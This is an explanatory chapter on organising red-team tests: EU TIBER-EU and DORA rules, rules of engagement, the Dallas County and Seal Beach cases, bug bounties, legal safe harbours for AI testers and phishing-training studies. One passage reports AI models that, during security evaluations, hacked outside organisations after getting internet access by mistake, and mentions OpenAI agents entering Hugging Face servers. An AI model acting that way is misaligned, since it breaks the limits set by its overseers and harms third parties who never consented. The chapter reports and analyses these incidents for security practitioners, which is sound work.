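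The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the EU's binding rules for such tests, forbids testers to intentionally compromise the continuity of a critical function or to change information in an uncontrolled way. On a live system, the red team can therefore show only that it could have taken the final step of a disruptive attack, and the engineers who run the system have to judge what would have followed. Taking that step on a duplicate gives better evidence, provided that the duplicate behaves like the original.

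### Scope and flags in TIBER-EU

TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming) is the European scheme for testing financial firms. The ECB and the EU's national central banks published it in 2018, and twenty European countries have adopted it. Although designed for finance, the procedure works for any organisation that can say which of its activities matter most.

A bank first lists all its critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its ability to meet the conditions of its licence. It then decides which of them to include in the test and explains why it left out the others. The ECB considers ten functions a sensible maximum. Each system in scope gets at least one flag. The bank has six months from the official notification to finish the document setting out these decisions, and its board has to approve it.

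The scope limits a red team's goals much more than its routes to them. A team trying to reach the bank's payment system may go through any part of the bank's computer network, because a real attacker would. If the bank allowed attacks only on the payment system itself, it would learn little about whether someone could reach that system from a poorly guarded office computer.

The bank can revise the flags after it has studied its likely attackers, and again during the attack. This could let a bank replace a flag that the red team is about to capture, or let a red team swap a hard flag for an easy one. Under the delegated regulation, both the head of the control team and the supervising authority's test managers have to approve any change.

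### Choosing the adversary

In TIBER-EU, the bank hires a threat intelligence provider, an outside firm that studies the bank as an attacker would. The firm spends about four to six weeks on a targeted threat intelligence report. Part of the report covers what the bank exposes, such as leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble its own, software with known flaws and revealing posts by employees. The rest covers who might attack the bank, why and how.

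The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) asks the provider to rank attackers by intent and capability, give evidence for each, and explain why it ruled out others. The bank helps by describing its business, including planned mergers and the kinds of clients that might interest a foreign intelligence agency. In a sample table, the ECB compares two criminal groups and a state-backed group across three functions. All three groups want personal data, but the criminals would sell it and the state-backed group would use it to monitor opponents.

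Because of this difference, the bank should think about the adversary before it fixes the objective. A gang that wants to sell customer files needs many of them and may not mind if the bank notices afterwards. A foreign agency might want to read the accounts of three exiled journalists, month after month, without anyone noticing. Copying 100 marked records is a good objective for a red team imitating the gang. A red team imitating the agency should instead read the same three invented customers' records every week for a month.

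The provider then proposes attack scenarios, generally at least six, that together target every function in scope. The head of the control team picks at least three, based on the provider's recommendation, the authority's views, the bank's size and risks, and the red team's judgement of what is feasible. The ECB also suggests considering how much noise each attack will make. A noisy attack may make the blue team more watchful, so it usually makes sense to run it last.

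The chosen scenarios have to include at least one attack on confidentiality, one on integrity and one on availability. A bank whose directors worry only about stolen data must therefore also test whether someone could alter its payments or shut them down. This requirement is useful because directors tend to worry about whatever happened recently to another bank.

A company that can set its own rules can choose whether to name an adversary. Naming one keeps the test relevant and makes it harder for managers to dismiss the result as something no real criminal would attempt. However, intelligence firms know most about what attackers have already done. A red team with a free hand can follow any weakness it finds, including one that no known group has used. Its success is harder to interpret, because it may depend on skills that few of the company's real enemies have. The US Navy used both approaches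 in the 1970s. One team imitated Soviet officers, while the submarine programme studied what was physically possible.

The ECB combines the two. One of the chosen scenarios may be a "scenario X", which need not follow any known attacker and can use methods that the provider expects to see in future. In the other scenarios too, the red team may combine the techniques of several groups with similar aims. That gives it more options, but the resulting attacker may be more capable than any of those groups. Profiles also go out of date. The ECB's July 2026 letter to large banks about AI-enabled attackers, summarised in *ECB requires action plan on AI-enabled cyber threats by 31 October 2026* (ADVISORI, 2026), is a reason to recheck any older rating of a gang's capability.

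### The test plan and help for a stuck team

The red team turns the chosen scenarios into a test plan, usually in two to three weeks. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the plan sets out the attacker, the flags, the expected route and the techniques for each scenario, with alternatives in case the first approach fails. It also divides the time into "in" (entering the bank's systems), "through" (moving around them and reaching the flag) and "out" (withdrawing).

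For the theft of customer records, the plan might allow four weeks for getting in, six for moving through and two for getting out. The dates also let the control team point out that the accountants close the quarter in week nine. The red team can depart from the plan, and the ECB expects it to improvise if a route closes, as an attacker would.

A team may still get stuck because the defences are good or time has run out. The control team can then give it what the ECB calls a leg-up. This might be information, such as a network diagram, or access, such as an ordinary employee's account. The delegated regulation allows this help only when the testers cannot advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative. The ECB also rules out handing over the flag or switching off security controls.

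The test plan should state what each leg-up consists of, who will provide it and by what date. In the bank's case, the control team could agree to supply a branch employee's account if the red team has not got in by the end of week four. Without a date, a team too proud to ask for help might spend ten weeks trying to get in on its own. The control team also has to prepare the account in advance, since an urgent request for a new employee's login in the middle of a test could arouse suspicion.

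### What EU law requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU regulation on computer risks in finance, has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires the financial firms that the authorities identify to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though the authority can ask a particular firm to test more or less often. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions, on the live systems that support them.

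The European Commission settled the details in the delegated regulation, which came into force in July 2025. By default, the following firms have to test:

- banks that regulators have classed as systemically important, globally or otherwise, and banks that are part of such a group
- payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two years
- electronic money institutions that passed the same threshold, or had more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding, in each of those years
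- central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers
- electronic trading venues with the largest national share of certain markets, or more than 5 percent of an EU market
- insurers that pass two successive sets of size thresholds, the first of which includes more than €1.5 billion of yearly premiums

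An authority can release a firm on this list if its importance or risks don't justify a test. It can also add a firm after assessing the firm's importance and dependence on computers. DORA exempts microenterprises and certain small firms. The insurer with 900 employees would almost certainly fall below the thresholds.

The active attack must last at least twelve weeks, and longer if the scope or the size of the firm requires it. In the preamble, the European Commission bases this minimum on experience with TIBER-EU but gives no figures. Twelve weeks is a reasonable allowance for three scenarios, though not an estimate of how long a real attacker would need. If the firm uses all the time allowed for preparation and reports, the whole test takes more than a year.

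The large banks that the ECB supervises directly, known as significant institutions, may use only outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must use outside testers for every third test. The intelligence provider always comes from outside the firm.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for significant institutions, explains that only DORA and the delegated regulation are binding and that they take precedence over TIBER-EU. The three scenarios, the twelve weeks and the contents of the intelligence report and test plan are compulsory because the European Commission copied them into the regulation, while the ceiling of ten functions and the longlist of six scenarios are only advice. A voluntary test by a significant institution does not count towards the three-year requirement, however closely it follows TIBER-EU.

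### How much to tell the red team

In a "black box" test, the red team knows only what it can discover. In a "grey box" test, the client gives it some information, such as how the customer database works or who administers it. The client has to decide separately whether to give the red team access, such as an account inside the network, because a team can have either information or access without the other.

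A black box test shows how much an outsider can find out and may reveal that the bank publishes more than it should, but it takes a lot of time. The ECB leans towards giving the red team information, provided that an advanced attacker with more time and no legal or moral limits could have obtained it. Its reason is that real attackers may prepare for months and can ignore the law, while a red team has a budget and a deadline. In the ECB's experience, firms that share more relevant information gain more from the test.

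That condition is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can be certain that a gang would have discovered the name of the backup server. The control team should at least write down what it gave the red team and how it thinks an attacker might have learned it. If the red team reaches the records using a network diagram, the bank should ask who can open that diagram.

### Starting outside or inside

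A red team that starts outside tests the whole route to the goal, including the defences that keep most attackers out. The result is easy to explain to directors, because the team had to do everything a real gang would. However, the team may spend most of its time getting in, and a lucky guess or an alert receptionist can determine how the rest of the test goes.

An assumed breach suits a bank that expects an employee to give away a password sooner or later, and it is also the natural way to imitate a dishonest employee. It doesn't test the outer defences, and the result depends heavily on which account the team receives. An administrator's account lets the team skip both breaking in and much of the work of gaining further access inside the network, so an ordinary branch employee's account is usually a fairer start.

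A TIBER-EU test normally starts outside the target's systems, with "leg-ups" (help for the testers in gaining access) held in reserve. The regulation requires scenarios to describe the attack from start to finish and test plans to allow time for getting in, so a bank could hardly start every scenario from the inside.

Some invented probabilities show the difference. Suppose a gang like the one in the bank's profile has a 0.6 chance of getting in. Once in, it has a 0.5 chance of moving to a system from which it can reach the database, and from there a 0.4 chance of copying the records. A full attempt therefore has a 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12 percent, chance of success. An assumed breach skips the first stage, so its chance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or 20 percent. The first figure is the bank's risk from a gang that is still outside, and the second is its risk once the gang has got in.

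On average, 100 full attempts would end as follows:

| Where the attempt ends | Attempts | Defences left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 40 | Those inside the network and those around the records |
| Moving inside | 30 | Those around the records |
| Reaching the records | 18 | None on the route taken |
| With the records copied | 12 | None on the route taken |

The red team fails in 88 of the 100 attempts, but only 18 of those failures provide evidence about the defences around the records. In the other 70, the team never reaches those defences, so the result would have been the same if the bank had left the database unprotected. Half of all assumed-breach tests would reach the defences, compared with 30 percent of full attempts.

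The starting point also affects which improvements a later test can detect. If the bank strengthens its login checks and halves the chance of getting in, a full attempt succeeds 6 percent of the time, but an assumed breach still succeeds 20 percent of the time. If it instead restricts exports from the database and halves the chance of success at the last stage, a full attempt succeeds 6 percent of the time and an assumed breach 10 percent.

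Repeating the test can raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each full attempt has a 12 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, three attempts all fail with a probability of 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or about 68 percent, so at least one succeeds about 32 percent of the time. But repeated attempts on one bank are seldom independent. If the same locked door stops the team every time, the second and third attempts add nothing and the chance stays at 12 percent. A team that learns from its failures, however, may do better than its first attempt suggests. The three scenarios of a TIBER-EU test aren't three independent repeats of one attempt, because they have different flags and the same red team usually carries them all out against the same blue team.

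Even with three independent attempts, there is a 34 percent chance that none of them reaches the defences around the records. Leg-ups are cheaper than repeated attempts. If the control team helps whenever the red team gets stuck at either of the first two stages, all 100 attempts test those defences and 40 end with the records copied. Without help, the red team would have managed only 12 of those 40. The delegated regulation requires the red team to list every leg-up in its report. Without that list, a director could easily mistake the 40 percent success rate for the risk from outsiders.

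## Authorisation, secrecy and limits on harm

Most of what a red team does would be a crime without permission. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access computers without authorisation, and police could mistake a tester who enters an office at night for a burglar. Before the attack starts, the control team therefore has to get permission from everyone entitled to give it, agree with the red team on what is off limits, and decide who else may know about the attack.

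### Who can consent

An organisation can consent to an attack only on what it controls, which is often less than its managers assume. The directors of the bank with 200 invented customers can let a red team into the bank's database. But another company may store the nightly backup, a landlord may own the lobby, and many employees probably read their work mail on their own phones. The directors cannot authorise attacks on any of these, so the control team has to get each owner's written agreement or tell the red team to stay away.

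Leaving a supplier's systems out of the test makes it less realistic, because a criminal gang would be willing to attack through the supplier. DORA, the EU regulation, requires a financial firm to arrange for its suppliers of computer services to take part if their systems are in scope. Where no such law applies, a supplier may refuse, since an attack on a shared system could hurt other customers. The red team can still test the company's end of the connection, for instance by starting with the kind of login that the supplier's engineers use.

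The person who signs the authorisation also needs the power to grant it. A head of security can run a test, but a director or the company's lawyer is a safer signatory.

Testers who enter buildings carry a letter of authorisation. A useful letter names the testers, the premises, the dates and hours, and the permitted acts, and gives phone numbers for two people who can be reached at any hour. A police officer should still look up the organisation's number independently, since a burglar could forge a letter and list an accomplice's number. The letter is only evidence of consent, and it won't help much if the officer thinks the person who signed it had no right to consent.

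### The arrests in Dallas County

In 2019 Iowa's judicial branch hired a security firm to test its computers and buildings. The firm sent Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the authorisation covered five locations and included a specific request for covert entry after hours. At one location a state trooper came across them, checked their authorisation and let them continue. Their client contact emailed his congratulations the next morning, after finding their business card on his desk.

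DeMercurio and Wynn found an unlocked door at the Dallas County courthouse late at night. They closed it, got past it again to document the weakness, and set off the alarm. Six officers arrived, confirmed who they were and said they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that Leonard spent less than a minute with them before deciding to jail them. They faced felony charges carrying up to seven years in prison. The magistrate who dealt with them the next morning didn't know the state had hired them, and later said she would probably have released them if she had.

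Leonard argued at the time that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state could not authorise anyone to break into it. The state court administration said that it had not intended or anticipated forced entry into a building. Prosecutors dropped the charges in early 2020, and on 21 January 2026 the two men settled their lawsuit against the county and Leonard for $600,000. DeMercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but a settlement ends a lawsuit without deciding who was right. The sum does suggest that the county doubted it would win at trial.

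Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the judicial branch, and says the test was to be kept from law enforcement so that its results would be valid. It was reasonable to keep it from the deputies on patrol, whose response was worth measuring, but much less reasonable to keep it from the county that owned the building or the sheriff who policed it. The judicial branch should have asked the county to sign as well, and told the sheriff in person while asking him not to tell his deputies. He might have tipped them off anyway, but spoiling part of the test would have been a smaller loss than two testers in jail and, by the testers' account, new state restrictions that "dramatically limit" such testing in Iowa.

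### The rules of engagement, clause by clause

The letter of authorisation is meant for people who don't know the red team, while the rules of engagement set out for the team where its permission ends. The insurer with 900 employees might need ten pages of rules.

The scope clause lists the systems, premises and people that the red team may attack. Networks seldom match their diagrams, so the clause should also cover what the team does when it finds something unlisted, and the safe default is to stop and ask.

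Automated attackers need physical or technical barriers as well as written rules. In July 2026 Anthropic confirmed that three of its Claude models had hacked outside organisations during security evaluations, after somebody inadvertently gave them internet access (Kelley, 2026, *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*). The company had reviewed its own models because two OpenAI agents had entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Zimmermann, 2026, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*). By September Anthropic was testing again under new security rules. It attributed the incidents partly to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developer did not want (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*). None of the outside organisations had agreed to a test, and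 disconnecting the models from the internet would have protected those organisations better than a better-written scope clause.

The next clause forbids the insurer's red team to stop claims payments, delete data, pose as police officers, offer bribes or threaten anyone. A real gang might do all of these, so the test is deliberately less realistic. It also helps to list acts that the team may carry out only after phoning for approval, such as installing a program on the server that pays claims. Without that list, the team must either avoid the server altogether or take a risk that nobody has approved.

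The hours allowed for testing are also a compromise, because an attack at night is realistic, but the engineer who can fix anything that breaks is asleep. The insurer could allow quiet logins at any time and restrict riskier steps to weekdays when a database engineer is on duty. For entry into buildings, the clause should give clock times, since "after hours" can mean seven in the evening to one person and two in the morning to another.

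The fifty marked records spare the red team from copying real customers' files, but it will see personal data anyway. A team searching a shared drive for passwords may open a colleague's sick note. The clause should tell it to:

- read no more than it needs to establish what the file is
- record that it could open the file, without keeping the contents
- encrypt anything it does keep, and delete it by a fixed date
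- pass any sign of a crime to the insurer's lawyer instead of investigating it

The insurer cannot waive its customers' rights by agreeing to the test. In the EU, data protection law applies to a red team that copies personal data, as it does to anyone else who copies it.

Each side also names at least two emergency contacts who can make decisions at any hour. They should use phones that don't depend on the insurer's network, because the red team or a real intruder may be reading the company's email. A code word lets each side check who is calling. Without one, an analyst who suspects a test could end it by calling the red team and claiming to be the head of security.

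Under the stopping clause, the red team pauses the test if the claims system slows down, if the team finds itself on another company's machine, if an employee is about to call the police, or if anybody might get hurt. Either side can also call a pause without giving a reason, and the red team must then say what it has left running. The test ends permanently if the control team can no longer keep it safe. In case something still goes wrong, DORA requires testers of financial firms to carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

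### Telling a test from a real intrusion

A real intruder may break in during the weeks of the test. If the control team assumes that every alarm comes from the red team, it may tell an analyst to leave a burglar alone. The rules of engagement should therefore include a procedure along these lines:

1. The blue team reports an alarm in the usual way, and the report reaches somebody on the control team.
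2. That person sends the red team the time, the machine and the account, and asks whether it was responsible.
3. The red team checks its log and answers within half an hour, day or night.
4. If the answer is yes, the blue team carries on investigating without being told. If it is no, the control team pauses the test, tells the blue team about it and treats the intrusion as real.

An answer of "probably" or no answer at all counts as a no. The procedure only works if the red team records every action as it happens, with the time and the account it used. The log also protects the testers if someone later suspects them of causing a crash, as happened to Karger and Schell.

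### What secrecy costs

The control team should be the smallest group that can see the alarms, stop the test and speak for the organisation. At the insurer, three people are enough. Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, only those who need to may know about a bank's test, and the control team should be told of any detection and contain the response if necessary. Each additional person might warn a friend or change their own routine, for example by staying late on the evening of an attack. The head of the blue team is the hardest person to leave out because she knows the defences best, but the test assesses her own team's work, so the control team needs somebody above her instead.

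Secrecy uses up money and goodwill. Analysts who don't know the attack is simulated may work through the night, cancel their leave or call in expensive investigators. They may report a breach to a regulator or warn customers about it. They may also disconnect the claims system to keep the red team out, which could delay payments to policyholders. The control team has to let the response run long enough to learn something from it, but step in before it harms anyone outside the organisation. This takes judgement and some nerve. Deception can also distress the employees who fall for it.

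A less obvious drawback of a small control team is that it can lack relevant knowledge. Nobody could ask the payroll clerk whether a scan might disrupt the old payroll server, because the clerk wasn't allowed to know about the scan. The insurer can reduce the resentment by announcing once a year that tests take place, without giving dates. But some employees will then dismiss a real alarm as a drill, so the insurer must also tell everyone to treat every alarm as real.

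### The hostage at Seal Beach

In March 1986, the US Navy seized Ronald Sheridan as a hostage in an exercise at its weapons station in Seal Beach, California. Sheridan, second-in-command of the station's civilian security force, knew that the base was rehearsing for a terrorist attack, but not that he would be the hostage. He gave his account in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Weapons Base Guard, Wife Recall 30 Hours of Terror* (1987).

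As Sheridan left home for work at half past three in the morning, a man with a gun stepped out by the garage, showed a badge and told him that he was part of the exercise. Sheridan's wife Margaret was standing at the front door with a loaded revolver, as she did every morning. She aimed at the stranger three times while her husband shouted that it was only an exercise, which she didn't believe. When she phoned the base, someone told her not to call the police.

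The men took Sheridan to a motel and watched television with him until late afternoon, when they learned by telephone that they would have to stay the night. He asked to leave, but they refused. Then a video crew arrived with six to eight other men. Sheridan alleges that they put a pillowcase over his head, kicked and punched him, and pushed his head into a toilet and a bathtub, for about fifteen minutes in all. One of them apologised afterwards, saying, "It wasn't supposed to come to that." They released him the next morning, about thirty hours after his capture.

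The Sheridans sued the federal government for more than $6 million in March 1987, claiming bruises, pinched nerves and a dislocated rib. Their lawyer said the men "were simulating interrogation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Alleges Navy Team Kidnaped and Beat Him*. The navy would not comment while its legal department investigated. Its position is known mostly from the same lawyer, who said in the Los Angeles Times' *Week in Review* (1987) that officials regarded Sheridan as a navy employee and that one had called him a "crybaby". The newspaper's reports cover the suit's filing but not its outcome, so the beating remains an allegation.

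Sheridan had been willing to take part in an exercise, and the navy seems to have thought that his job supplied any further consent it needed. But an employer's authority to approve attacks on its own fences and computers doesn't extend to physical assaults on its employees. Anyone a red team plans to seize or restrain must agree to that specific treatment in advance and have a safe word that stops it immediately. Somebody outside the red team should be in the room to enforce this.

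Even if Sheridan exaggerated the violence, the plan sent an armed stranger to a house where a frightened woman had a loaded gun. She could easily have killed him. The navy also gained very little from the surprise. The exercise was meant to test the base's response to a terrorist attack, and a volunteer who had known for weeks that he would be the hostage would have served just as well.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

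A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws, provided they follow published rules. Those rules take the place of a signed contract, and usually nobody inside the company knows when an attack is coming or what its goal is. The attacker depends on the company's consent, as in a red team test, though a bug bounty isn't a red team test in the strict sense.

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, and the agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, staffing and administration.

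The *Washington Post* saw a draft of Cathedral's report and obtained Anthropic's response. The fullest summary of the quarrel over the rules is in Chinese, in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The two companies' accounts compare as follows:

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | The agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
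| What they reached | Meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models | A limited set of sales, staffing and IT systems, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights |
| Conduct | It kept its access to data to the absolute minimum | It did not fully follow the rules or disclose everything it had done |
| Importance | Flaws in ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced organisations | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

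Much of this is compatible. The 12 hours and the several days may be counted from different starting points, and the "limited set" of systems Anthropic described, quoted by Yildirim (2026) in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, can still contain everyone's salary. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic told the *Post* that its monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. It is unclear from this statement how much the monitoring missed.

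Both companies had reasons to tell the story their own way, since Anthropic would rather not look careless and Cathedral sells security. About a week after the disclosure, OpenAI hired Cathedral to strengthen its own defences and said it was more than quadrupling its rewards for critical findings (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*). Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view supports Cathedral on the flaws but doesn't settle whether it followed the rules. To settle that, an outsider would have to compare the rules with a complete log of what the agents did.

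Anthropic could invite strangers to attack its own systems, but the flaws were in other companies' products, which raises the question of those suppliers' consent. Cathedral says it notified the suppliers, which it has not named, but notifying a supplier of a flaw is different from getting permission to look for one. A company that runs a bug bounty should therefore say whether testers may go through its suppliers' software, and how far they may go once they have proved a flaw exists. It should also require a full log from anyone who wants the promise of legal protection.

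### Legal protection for outside testers of AI

An outside tester of an AI system in 2026 relies mostly on promises from the company under test. One such promise, called a safe harbour, is not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. OpenAI's disclosure policy, as published in 2023, treated such research as authorised. But it warned that the company could not authorise work on other firms' products or guarantee that those firms would not sue, which would give little reassurance to somebody in Cathedral's position.

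Promises to protect researchers who report security flaws can also leave out people who test how a model behaves. OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty excluded the content of the model's answers, so it did not cover a researcher who got the model to give dangerous advice. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and a researcher who tries may lose the account needed for the research.

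American law adds a little protection. Since May 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. A later administration can withdraw this policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against breaking digital locks.

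In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour for good-faith research into harmful behaviour as well as security flaws. The second was to protect researchers from losing their accounts by having independent bodies such as universities help decide who counts as a researcher, or at least to offer a fair appeal after a suspension. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

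Companies object that anyone they catch misusing a model can claim to have been testing it. This is a weak objection to the legal promise, which a company can make conditional on prompt reporting and no harm to others. It is a stronger objection to protecting accounts, because the company has to decide whether to block a user while the dangerous requests are still coming in. Registering researchers in advance would solve most of this, but it would exclude unvetted people who may find what the approved researchers miss. A safe harbour also needs rules on disclosure, because some findings, such as a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model, can do harm if published before the company has a fix.

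In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that lets vetted cybersecurity professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). This permission is valuable, but a researcher should still get a separate written promise not to sue. Anthropic also chooses who gets in, and might prefer testers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Under an ordinary safe harbour, too, the company usually makes the first decision about whether a researcher kept to the rules. After the quarrel with Cathedral, a cautious researcher may want an independent referee named in advance.

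## Testing people through social engineering

The insurer's red team got its first password with a message about the holiday-booking system. The message tested the login system and the help desk as well as the employee who typed in the password. The login system let in anyone who had the password, and the help desk did not pass on the two reports it received. Some of the insurer's 900 employees will always be tired, hurried or new, but it can fix the login system and the way the help desk handles reports.

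Social engineering is most useful as a test of procedures. Nearly every organisation has rules about who may reset a password or let a visitor past reception, and they work well enough for ordinary requests. A social engineer gives employees a believable reason to make an exception. The test shows whether they follow the rule anyway, and whether those who become suspicious tell someone who can act on it.

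### Messages, calls and visits

The red team should decide which control it is testing before it decides how to approach anyone.

| Approach | What the red team tries to obtain | Control under test | What a good response includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message asking for a password | A login that works | Phishing-resistant login | A report, followed by a warning to everyone else who received the message |
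| Message asking for new payment details | A change to a test supplier's account | Confirmation through a phone number already on file | The finance team tells the security team |
| Telephone call to the help desk | A new password for a test account | Identity checks | The agent records the refused call |
| Visit to a building | Entry to an agreed room | Visitor rules | Somebody calls reception or a guard |

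A phishing-resistant login is one that an employee cannot give away by mistake. Passwords and six-digit codes sent to a phone are not phishing-resistant, because an employee can type them into a fake page. A hardware security key is, because it works only with the address of the real website. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, recommend these keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, though they warn that both can be awkward to use.

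But people lose their keys, and the help desk usually has to replace them. This makes it an attractive target for a telephone pretext, a call under an invented identity. The criminals known as Scattered Spider reportedly got into MGM Resorts, a casino company, in 2023 by phoning its help desk. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, put the cost to MGM at an estimated $100 million.

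A good identity check relies on something the caller can't look up. The agent can ring back on the number in the staff record or ask the employee's manager, whereas a date of birth proves very little. In a test, the red team should ask for access to an account that the control team has set up, so that no real employee gets locked out. It should also make several calls, because a single call mostly shows how one agent behaves. The control team then notes where each call ended and whether the agent recorded it, because a caller who is refused can try another agent if nobody records the refusal.

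A visit by a tester checks whether reception signs people in, whether a visitor's pass opens only the doors it should, and whether employees do anything about a stranger. Most people find it rude to challenge someone in a corridor, so a sensible rule gives them an easier option, such as a number to call. If five employees walk past a tester, the control team should find out whether any of them knew the number before concluding they were careless.

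The large field studies below all concern email, so an organisation that tests its staff with phone calls or visits has no comparable figures and has to judge the results by its own rules.

### Why click rates from different messages cannot be compared

Many companies send simulated phishing messages to their staff and tell the board what percentage clicked. That percentage depends so heavily on the message that the board can learn little about the staff from it alone.

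Click rates in simulated phishing can depend heavily on the message. Ho and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, an American medical centre with 19,789 active full-time employees. The centre used ten different messages. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended email account, compared with 27.7 percent for one about the dress code and 30.8 percent for one about holiday policy. Even the click rates for two messages about staff benefits differed by a factor of four.

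A company that sent the holiday message in January and the account message in June could report that clicks had fallen by 94 percent, even if no employee had learned anything. A security firm that wants to keep its contract could easily arrange the tests this way.

The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes a two-step method for rating how hard a phishing message is to recognise. The rater first counts the cues that might give the message away, which come in 23 kinds across five groups: errors, technical signs such as a disguised link, visual presentation, language, and common tactics such as an offer that is too good to be true. Three spelling mistakes count as three cues. The rater then scores how well the message fits the recipients' work and current events. Messages with few cues and a close fit are the hardest to spot.

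Rozema and Davis tried the scale on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Three of the firm's security staff rated nineteen messages, and each employee received one. Employees clicked on 7.0 percent of the messages rated easy and 15.0 percent of those rated hard. The scale is therefore informative, but this twofold difference is much smaller than the seventeenfold one in San Diego. Two messages with the same rating may still have very different click rates. Ratings also depend on the audience, so comparisons between companies are doubtful.

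To find out whether its staff have improved, a company can split them randomly into two halves and use two messages. In the first year, one half receives message A and the other message B, and in the second year they swap. Each message then counts equally in both years' averages. The swap can't correct for employees who remember the message or hear about it from colleagues.

### What training changes

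Organizations usually respond to a bad phishing test result by training the people who clicked, often through a page that opens as soon as they click, but the evidence that this training works is poor.

At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of training page with a control group that saw only an error message. On average, the training groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later than people who left one unfinished, but this may be because conscientious employees are more likely to finish lessons. The centre's compulsory annual course made no detectable difference, as employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

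An earlier trial had a worse outcome. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 of a company's more than 56,000 employees for fifteen months, during which each received eight simulated phishing messages. The half who were shown a training page if they fell for a message clicked 3,593 times in all, compared with 3,087 for the other half. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. False reassurance could plausibly explain the extra clicks, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

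Rozema and Davis found no significant effect of training on clicks or reports, but their untrained group of 462 people was too small to detect a benefit as small as the one found in San Diego. Together, the three trials suggest that training has almost no effect on clicks and may slightly increase or reduce them. Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, attribute any benefit to the periodic reminder that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the training material.

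Companies without a control group can easily misjudge the effect of phishing training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied seventeen rounds of simulated phishing among 19,341 staff at an American university. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, against 9.3 percent for everyone else. This gap overstates any harm done by the training page, because only people who click see it, and some of them were more prone to click to begin with. After allowing for that, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

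Warnings worked much better than training in the trial by Lain and colleagues. A short banner above the suspicious message cut clicks by about two thirds, and a longer banner did no better. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the company put banners only on its simulated messages, and some employees may have learned that a banner meant an exercise.

### Why reports may matter more

An attacker often needs only one click. If each recipient has a 10 percent chance of clicking, independently of the others, a message to fifty people has a 99.5 percent chance of getting at least one click. Training that lowered each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, the reduction measured in San Diego, would lower that figure to 98.7 percent. In San Diego, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once in eight months.

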